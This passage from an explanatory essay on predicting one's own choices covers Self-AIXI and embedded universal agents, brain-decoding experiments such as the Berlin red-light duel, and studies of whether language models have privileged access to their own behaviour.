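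This works well at breakfast, because tea tastes the same whether Katie chose it herself or by tossing a coin. It can go wrong when the result depends on why the agent acted. One example is a repeated version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor foresees which choice the program prefers but not its coin tosses.

| Program's preferred choice | It takes one box | It takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
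| One box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 (only by coin toss) |
| Both boxes | $0 (only by coin toss) | $1,000 |

Whichever choice the program prefers, its records show that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. If it chooses based on these records, it ends up with $1,000 in nearly every round, while a program that always preferred one box would get $1,000,000. The records describe random choices correctly, but they don't show what would happen if deliberation changed the program's preference. Defenders of taking both boxes would reply that only the $1,000 difference matters, because the predictor has already filled the boxes.

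### Self-AIXI

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate and gives simpler ones a higher probability. It plans its entire future to maximize expected reward. No computer could run it, and it treats itself as separate from the environment.

In 2023 Elliot Catt, Hutter and others proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own behaviour and plans only one step ahead. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. Self-AIXI has one set of beliefs about its environment and another about which policy it is following. For each action available now, it estimates the total reward it would get by taking that action and then behaving as it expects to. It takes the action with the highest estimate, then updates its beliefs about its policy.

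Suppose a reward lies three rooms away. At first the agent cannot predict its own behaviour, so it learns only to take the reward from an adjacent room. Once it expects to do this, moving to that adjacent room looks attractive from further away. Its predictions of its own behaviour gradually replace a longer plan.

Self-AIXI can assign a probability to its next action before choosing, but it doesn't use that probability to choose. It compares the estimated rewards, and if they favour an action it had given a low probability, it takes that action and updates its self-predictions. If those predictions become accurate, it may be almost certain of what it will do and still have to make the comparison. It is then like the woman in Hieronymi's example, who knows that she will adopt a child and still has to decide.

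Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches AIXI's, given two main assumptions. One is that the policies Self-AIXI considers include the one it follows. This is hard to arrange because adding a policy changes the agent's predictions, which may change its best action. The agent may then no longer follow the policy just added. Reflective oracles solve this by letting a program make consistent predictions about programs that use the same predictions. Meulemans and colleagues apply them to Self-AIXI, as does *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025).

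The other assumption is, roughly, that an unusual action doesn't leave the agent's self-predictions much further from the best possible behaviour than its expected actions do. Catt and colleagues conjectured that this holds in all reasonable cases, but Meulemans and colleagues disprove it. For any fixed number of steps that the agent plans ahead, they construct an environment and a measure of simplicity for which the agent's behaviour never approaches the best, judged by its own beliefs.

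*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) avoids the unproved assumptions by adding random exploration to Self-AIXI and proves that the agent then comes close to the best possible behaviour in the long run. The agent falls slightly short because it never stops exploring.

### Predicting the agent and the world together

Self-AIXI has a model of itself, but what it learns from its actions never changes its beliefs about the rest of the world. Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation with agents that consider possible "universes", each a program that produces both the agent's actions and everything it observes. The agent chooses an action, observes the result, and uses both to update its beliefs about which universe it is in.

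The agent evaluates an action by calculating what it would expect if it learned that it had taken that action. Suppose it plays one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The agent assigns probability c to universes where the other player is an exact copy that always makes the same choice. In the remaining universes, the other player cooperates half the time. The agent starts out equally likely to cooperate or defect in every universe, so its choice isn't evidence about whether it has a copy.

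Expected value of cooperating = 3c + 1.5(1 − c) = 1.5 + 1.5c

Expected value of defecting = c + 3(1 − c) = 3 − 2c

Cooperating is better if c is greater than 3/7, or about 43%. The agent's choice is evidence of what its copy will do, but it doesn't cause the copy to cooperate.

To keep these values defined, Meulemans and colleagues require every possible series of actions and observations to have some probability, which they call a "grain of uncertainty". An agent can meet this condition without acting randomly, by giving some probability to a universe where everything happens at random. But this can produce odd estimates. Suppose an agent gives 99.9% to a universe where it always takes the ten-dollar bill, and 0.1% to one where everything is random. To estimate the value of taking the five, it must assume that it is in the random universe, since it never takes the five in the other one.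 The estimate may then have little to do with what taking the five would pay in the universe where the agent almost certainly lives.

This becomes serious if the agent regards any unusual action as a sign that it lives in a terrible universe, because it then never takes such an action and never discovers its mistake. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any deterministic policy, there are beliefs that make the policy look best and that experience never contradicts. Random exploration could correct the beliefs but could also do irreversible damage.

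They also describe a new kind of oracle, the reflective universal inductor, which answers questions about the agent's own predictions. They prove that it exists, and that agents using it come to predict their universe accurately, including their own actions. All the agents must share one oracle, which already contains consistent answers about what each expects the others to do. Neither the oracle nor the agents are computable, and it is not yet known whether practical approximations would keep these advantages.

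### Choosing a universe

According to Meulemans and colleagues, these agents act as if their actions decided which universe they live in. When an agent considers having tea, it sets aside every universe in which it has coffee. If it then has tea, none of the universes it set aside was the actual one. In a deterministic universe, the universe's program had already determined that the agent would have tea, and the choice only gave the agent evidence about which program that was.

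Meulemans and colleagues offer this as a model of free will in a world governed by physical laws. Because the agent doesn't know which universe it is in or which policy it is following, several futures are possible for it, even if only one is physically possible. They compare their view with the philosopher Christian List's argument that a person's mental state can leave several actions open even if the exact physical state of the world allows only one.

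Their convergence theorem raises a problem for this account. As an agent of this kind learns about itself, its predictions of its actions become more accurate. If its policy is deterministic, the probability it assigns to the action it is about to take approaches 1, leaving almost none for the alternatives. If its freedom consisted in uncertainty about its own policy, it would become less free as it learned about itself, even if it still chose in the same way.

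Meulemans and colleagues also appeal to Daniel Dennett's view that free will is a capacity for rational deliberation and control. This is the better part of their account, because an agent can keep that capacity when it is no longer uncertain about what it will do. It still compares the expected results of its actions each time, and would act differently if the comparison had a different result. Its choice is therefore deliberatively open however well it predicts itself, though a false belief about an action it never takes can still distort the comparison.

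## Experiments with people and language models on predicting one's own choices

Nobody can build Self-AIXI, but researchers have measured how well computers predict people's choices from their brain activity and how well language models predict their own answers. In most of these experiments, the person or model making the choice never received the prediction. The main exception is a study in Berlin, in which a computer monitored people's brain activity and turned on a red light when it detected that they were about to move.

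### Decoding a choice seconds ahead

In the 1980s the physiologist Benjamin Libet asked people to move whenever they felt the urge and to report when they had felt it. The readiness potential, an electrical signal over the brain's motor areas, began a few hundred milliseconds before the reported urge. Critics objected that people can't time their own decisions so precisely.

In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), Soon, Brass and colleagues looked for brain signals so early that small timing errors wouldn't matter. Participants lay in an fMRI scanner, which detects brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, and watched letters that changed every half-second. When they felt the urge, they pressed a button with their left or right index finger. They then identified the letter that had been on the screen when they decided. In nearly nine trials out of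 ten, they reported deciding within the last second before they pressed.

A program learned which local patterns of brain activity went with each button. Using activity at the very front of the brain, it could tell left from right better than chance seven seconds before people said they had decided. The scanner's signal lags behind the neurons, so the information may have been there up to ten seconds before. The program was right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The team tested 36 people, scanned only 14 who pressed both buttons about equally often without being told to, and excluded two of those from the analysis, leaving 12. *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI* (Bode, He and colleagues, 2011) later replicated the design with a more powerful scanner.

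An accuracy of 60% means ten more correct predictions in a hundred than coin tosses would give. Lloyd's wife did better at Josie's without a scanner. A record of past choices may also predict as well as the scanner does. A reader's comment on the blog Why Evolution Is True (2016) reports that Lages and Jaworska predicted button presses with about 60% accuracy from earlier presses alone, because people are bad at behaving randomly. Soon and colleagues had found that the order of presses looked random, and that the predictive signal grew with time since the previous press, so it was probably not left over from that press. These checks don't rule out a weak habit that influenced both the brain pattern and the choice. *Free will debates* adds that the early activity has more than one possible interpretation, and might, for example, reflect a slight leaning that the person could still overrule.

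The team analysed the scans afterwards, so no participant could have learned a prediction before deciding. John-Dylan Haynes, one of the researchers, said in a press release on the German science news service idw that the team had yet to find out whether people could reverse a decision that these brain areas had prepared. In *Decoding and predicting intentions* (2011), he called for experiments that would show people predictions of their decisions in real time.

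### A prediction for the opponent

*Predicting Action Content On-Line and in Real Time before Action Onset* (Maoz, Ye and colleagues, 2012) describes a computer that predicted people's choices in real time, before they acted. The participants were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. They played Matching Pennies with hands instead of coins. After a five-second countdown, the patient and an opponent each raised their left or right hand. The patient won 10 cents if they chose different sides and lost 10 cents if they chose the same side.

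Two patients played live games in which the computer predicted their choice half a second before the signal to move. A tone in the experimenter's earphone indicated which hand to raise to win. The predictions were correct in 72% of rounds for one patient and 63% for the other. With 72% accuracy, the experimenter gains an average of

0.72 × 10 − 0.28 × 10 = 4.4 cents per round.

When the researchers reanalysed recordings from seven patients without the limits of the live system, average accuracy rose to 83%. It reached 92% when the program skipped the 30% of rounds in which its confidence was lowest.

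These patients had a reason to be unpredictable, though each round was worth only 10 cents. The program used no record of their earlier choices, but brain signals may carry traces of past choices, so leaving out that record doesn't fully answer the objection about habit.

The experimenter received the prediction in time to use it, but the patient never received it. It affected how much money she won but not which hand she raised in that round. If she had heard and understood the tone, she could have raised the other hand, and the 72% figure doesn't show how often the computer would then have been right.

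### A duel with a red light

In the Berlin study, published in 2016, the person whose movement the computer was predicting received the signal. Schultze-Kraft (2016), the study's first author, describes it in *Brain-Computer Interfaces for Cognitive Neuroscience and Advanced Mental State Assessment*. Twelve people took part, but the team dropped two because their readiness potentials were too weak for the computer to detect reliably. The other ten played an average of 326 rounds each. When a circle on a screen turned green, they waited two seconds and could then press a pedal with their right foot whenever they liked. If it turned red, they had to hold still. They won points by pressing while the circle was green and lost points by pressing after it turned red.

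In the first stage, the red light came on at random times, and the computer learned to recognise each person's readiness potential from scalp electrode recordings. In the second stage, the computer turned on the red light whenever it detected a readiness potential, but the participants didn't know this. Before the third stage, the researchers told them that the computer was predicting when they would move, and asked them to be unpredictable.

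| How the round ended | Random lights | Computer predicts, people unaware | Computer predicts, people told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person pressed before any red light | 66.5% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
| Red light, but person still pressed | 1.2% | 19.5% | 22.8% |
| Red light, leg moved but person didn't press | 2.2% | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| Red light, no movement | 30.1% | 33.5% | 30.0% |

Random lights caught people moving in 3.4% of rounds, while the computer's lights caught them moving in 35% to 39%, so the computer was detecting a real signal.

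The readiness potential starts more than a second before a movement. If the red light came on more than about 200 milliseconds before the leg muscles became active, people hardly ever moved. If it came on later, they started to move anyway, although they could often stop before pressing the pedal. The researchers called this limit the point of no return. *Probing for Intentions* cites another experiment that put the limit at about 130 milliseconds, and *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* notes that it probably varies from one movement to the next. Earlier studies found that people take about 200 milliseconds to respond to a stop signal, so the limit may simply reflect their reaction time.

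When someone doesn't move after a red light, she may have cancelled a movement, or the computer may have wrongly predicted one. To help separate these cases, in 40% of the later rounds the computer recorded its predictions without turning on the light. Many of these silent predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before a movement. Since people hardly ever moved after a red light that early, the light had probably stopped movements that would otherwise have happened. The researchers also looked for a second brain signal of preparation, from a different source. A program used this signal to classify the rounds without movement with 58.9% accuracy, against 50% by chance, so at least some of those rounds were real cancellations, but this doesn't tell us how many.

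### Whether the red light tells people a prediction

The duel is the closest of these experiments to MacKay's imagined brain reader. In the duel, a computer inspects a person's brain, predicts that she will move, and signals her early enough that she can make the prediction false by staying still. If the signal comes later, she can no longer stop the movement, just as she couldn't stop a sneeze that was already under way.

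But the red light is an order to stop, and participants lost points if they pressed the pedal after it came on. In the second stage they didn't know that the light had anything to do with a prediction. The biologist Jerry Coyne objects on Why Evolution Is True that they were reacting to an outside signal, so the experiment shows little about whether people can veto their own decisions. It also doesn't test take-it-or-leave-it control over predictions, because the instructions allowed only one response.

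Those instructions made the participants behave rather like the two-light box. If the computer predicted a movement early enough and showed the red light, an obedient participant made the prediction false. In the great majority of rounds that the computer won, the light came on after the leg had started to move, too late to affect the outcome.

Knowing about the computer's predictions didn't help people evade them. They pressed before any red light about as often in the third stage as in the second, and their readiness potentials kept the same shape. An early report, *A Man vs. Machine Shootout Duel* (2014), concluded that people have very limited control over such signals. Scriven had the advantage of hearing each guess before he turned his head the other way, whereas the participants in the third stage knew only that the computer was guessing.

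Being able to cancel a movement also doesn't show that the future is nomically open, since the red light is one more cause. A cancellation without an outside signal may have earlier causes too. *There Is No Free Won't* (2013) found that, in 13 people, brain activity just before an instruction to decide predicted whether they would act quickly or hold back. Libet had hoped that a conscious veto would save free will. Reimer, in *What does it mean to inhibit an Action?*, criticises the Berlin study for adopting Libet's idea, though the researchers wrote that they used "veto" only to mean cancellation.

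Moving a foot at an arbitrary moment and choosing between two equivalent buttons both require little deliberation. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* reports experiments suggesting that the readiness potential found before arbitrary choices doesn't appear before more deliberate ones. We may therefore learn little from the point of no return about how Katie weighs a bad night's sleep against her doctor's advice.

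Believing that a prediction exists can change what people choose, even if they don't know what it is and so can't set out to defy it. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 1,305 people faced a version of Newcomb's problem. One box held a sure dollar. The other held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Participants could take both boxes or only the second. They knew that the AI had made a prediction, but not what it was. Over 40% treated the AI as an authority on what they would do, which multiplied by 3.39 the odds that they would give up the sure dollar and reduced earnings by 10.7% to 42.9%.

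### Language models that forecast their own answers

With language models, researchers can give an outsider the same evidence about a model's behaviour that they give the model itself, as Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) did in *Looking Inward*. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its output would be if it completed the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

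The researchers trained each model on 30,000 such questions, with answers taken from its actual behaviour, and tested it on new sets of prompts. They then trained a second model in the same way, with the same number of examples, to predict the first. Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while OpenAI's generally stronger GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. More examples didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

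The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers. On prompts where its answers had changed, it predicted its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although nobody had trained it to predict the new behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model simulates its own answer and then reads off the second character. This simulation needn't lead to the endless regress of the program `decide`, because the model simulates its answer to a different question from the one it is answering. The suggestion would also explain why the models failed with long outputs. When they predicted the name of the main character in a story they would write, they did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

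Models were no better than other models at predicting whether they themselves would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" or gave them a hint. In one such test, Llama predicted itself with 74.5% accuracy and GPT-4o predicted Llama with 76.5%. This matters when predictions are revealed to the chooser, because anyone looking for a self-consistent forecast has to know how she will respond to hearing it.

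### Later tests of privileged access

Researchers call a model's supposed advantage in knowing itself "privileged access", and later results conflict on whether it exists. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts Binder and colleagues' finding with a 2025 study of 21 models by Song and others. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that Song's team compared models' stated judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities the models assigned to sentences. After the team allowed for how similar the models were, a model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

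*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to reconcile the findings. It accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than other models, because each has access to the concepts it has learned. But it denies that this shows any awareness of their own processing.

Some of what looks like self-knowledge is also available to an outside observer. Comsa and Shanahan reported in 2025 that after writing a sentence, a model could identify its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a different model that saw the same prompt and sentence could infer the temperature just as accurately. When the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting was.

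*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) used an even simpler outsider, a linear probe, a basic statistical tool for reading information from a model's internal numbers. The probe used only the numbers that represent the input before the model processes it. In the paper's tests, it did as well as the model's own reports, so the model could have succeeded without inspecting its later processing. Self-simulation of the kind Binder and colleagues proposed would still involve privileged access, according to the paper, because an outsider can't recover the simulated answer from the prompt.

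*Would this change your answer?* (2026) applied Binder and colleagues' design to predictions of how a model would behave if its circumstances were different. It trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on claims about themselves and about each other. Training greatly improved each model's predictions of itself, but the other model predicted it equally well after the same training. Both models are small by 2026 standards, so stronger ones might do better. On the related task of predicting the effect of hints, Binder and colleagues found no privileged access, but Li and others did in 2026.

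There are also newer positive results. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) tests models on their own arbitrary preferences, which are harder to guess from general knowledge about language models. It reports evidence of the internal mechanism behind the models' self-knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

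### Showing the model its forecast

Binder and colleagues asked for each prediction in one conversation and ran the prompt it was about in another, so the model couldn't see its forecast and react to it. The later studies also measure how accurate models' reports are, not how models respond to forecasts. A model that predicted itself perfectly in such tests might still do the opposite of its forecast if it read the forecast first.

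An experimenter could test this by adding the forecast to the prompt. For example, the experimenter could have a model choose between "coffee" and "tea" at temperature zero, so that in principle the same prompt always produces the same answer. The model would run once with the forecast "You will choose coffee" and once with "You will choose tea". The two answers would show whether it follows the forecast, goes against it or picks the same drink either way.

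These two runs would show whether a self-consistent forecast exists for that prompt. They wouldn't show whether the model ought to believe that forecast, because that also depends on what the model would do if it read the forecast and disbelieved it. MacKay would have denied that a computer believes anything.

Experimenters can't do even the two runs with a person, because once Katie has heard one forecast, nobody can return her to her earlier state and try the other. They have to compare similar occasions instead, as the Berlin team did with its silent predictions.
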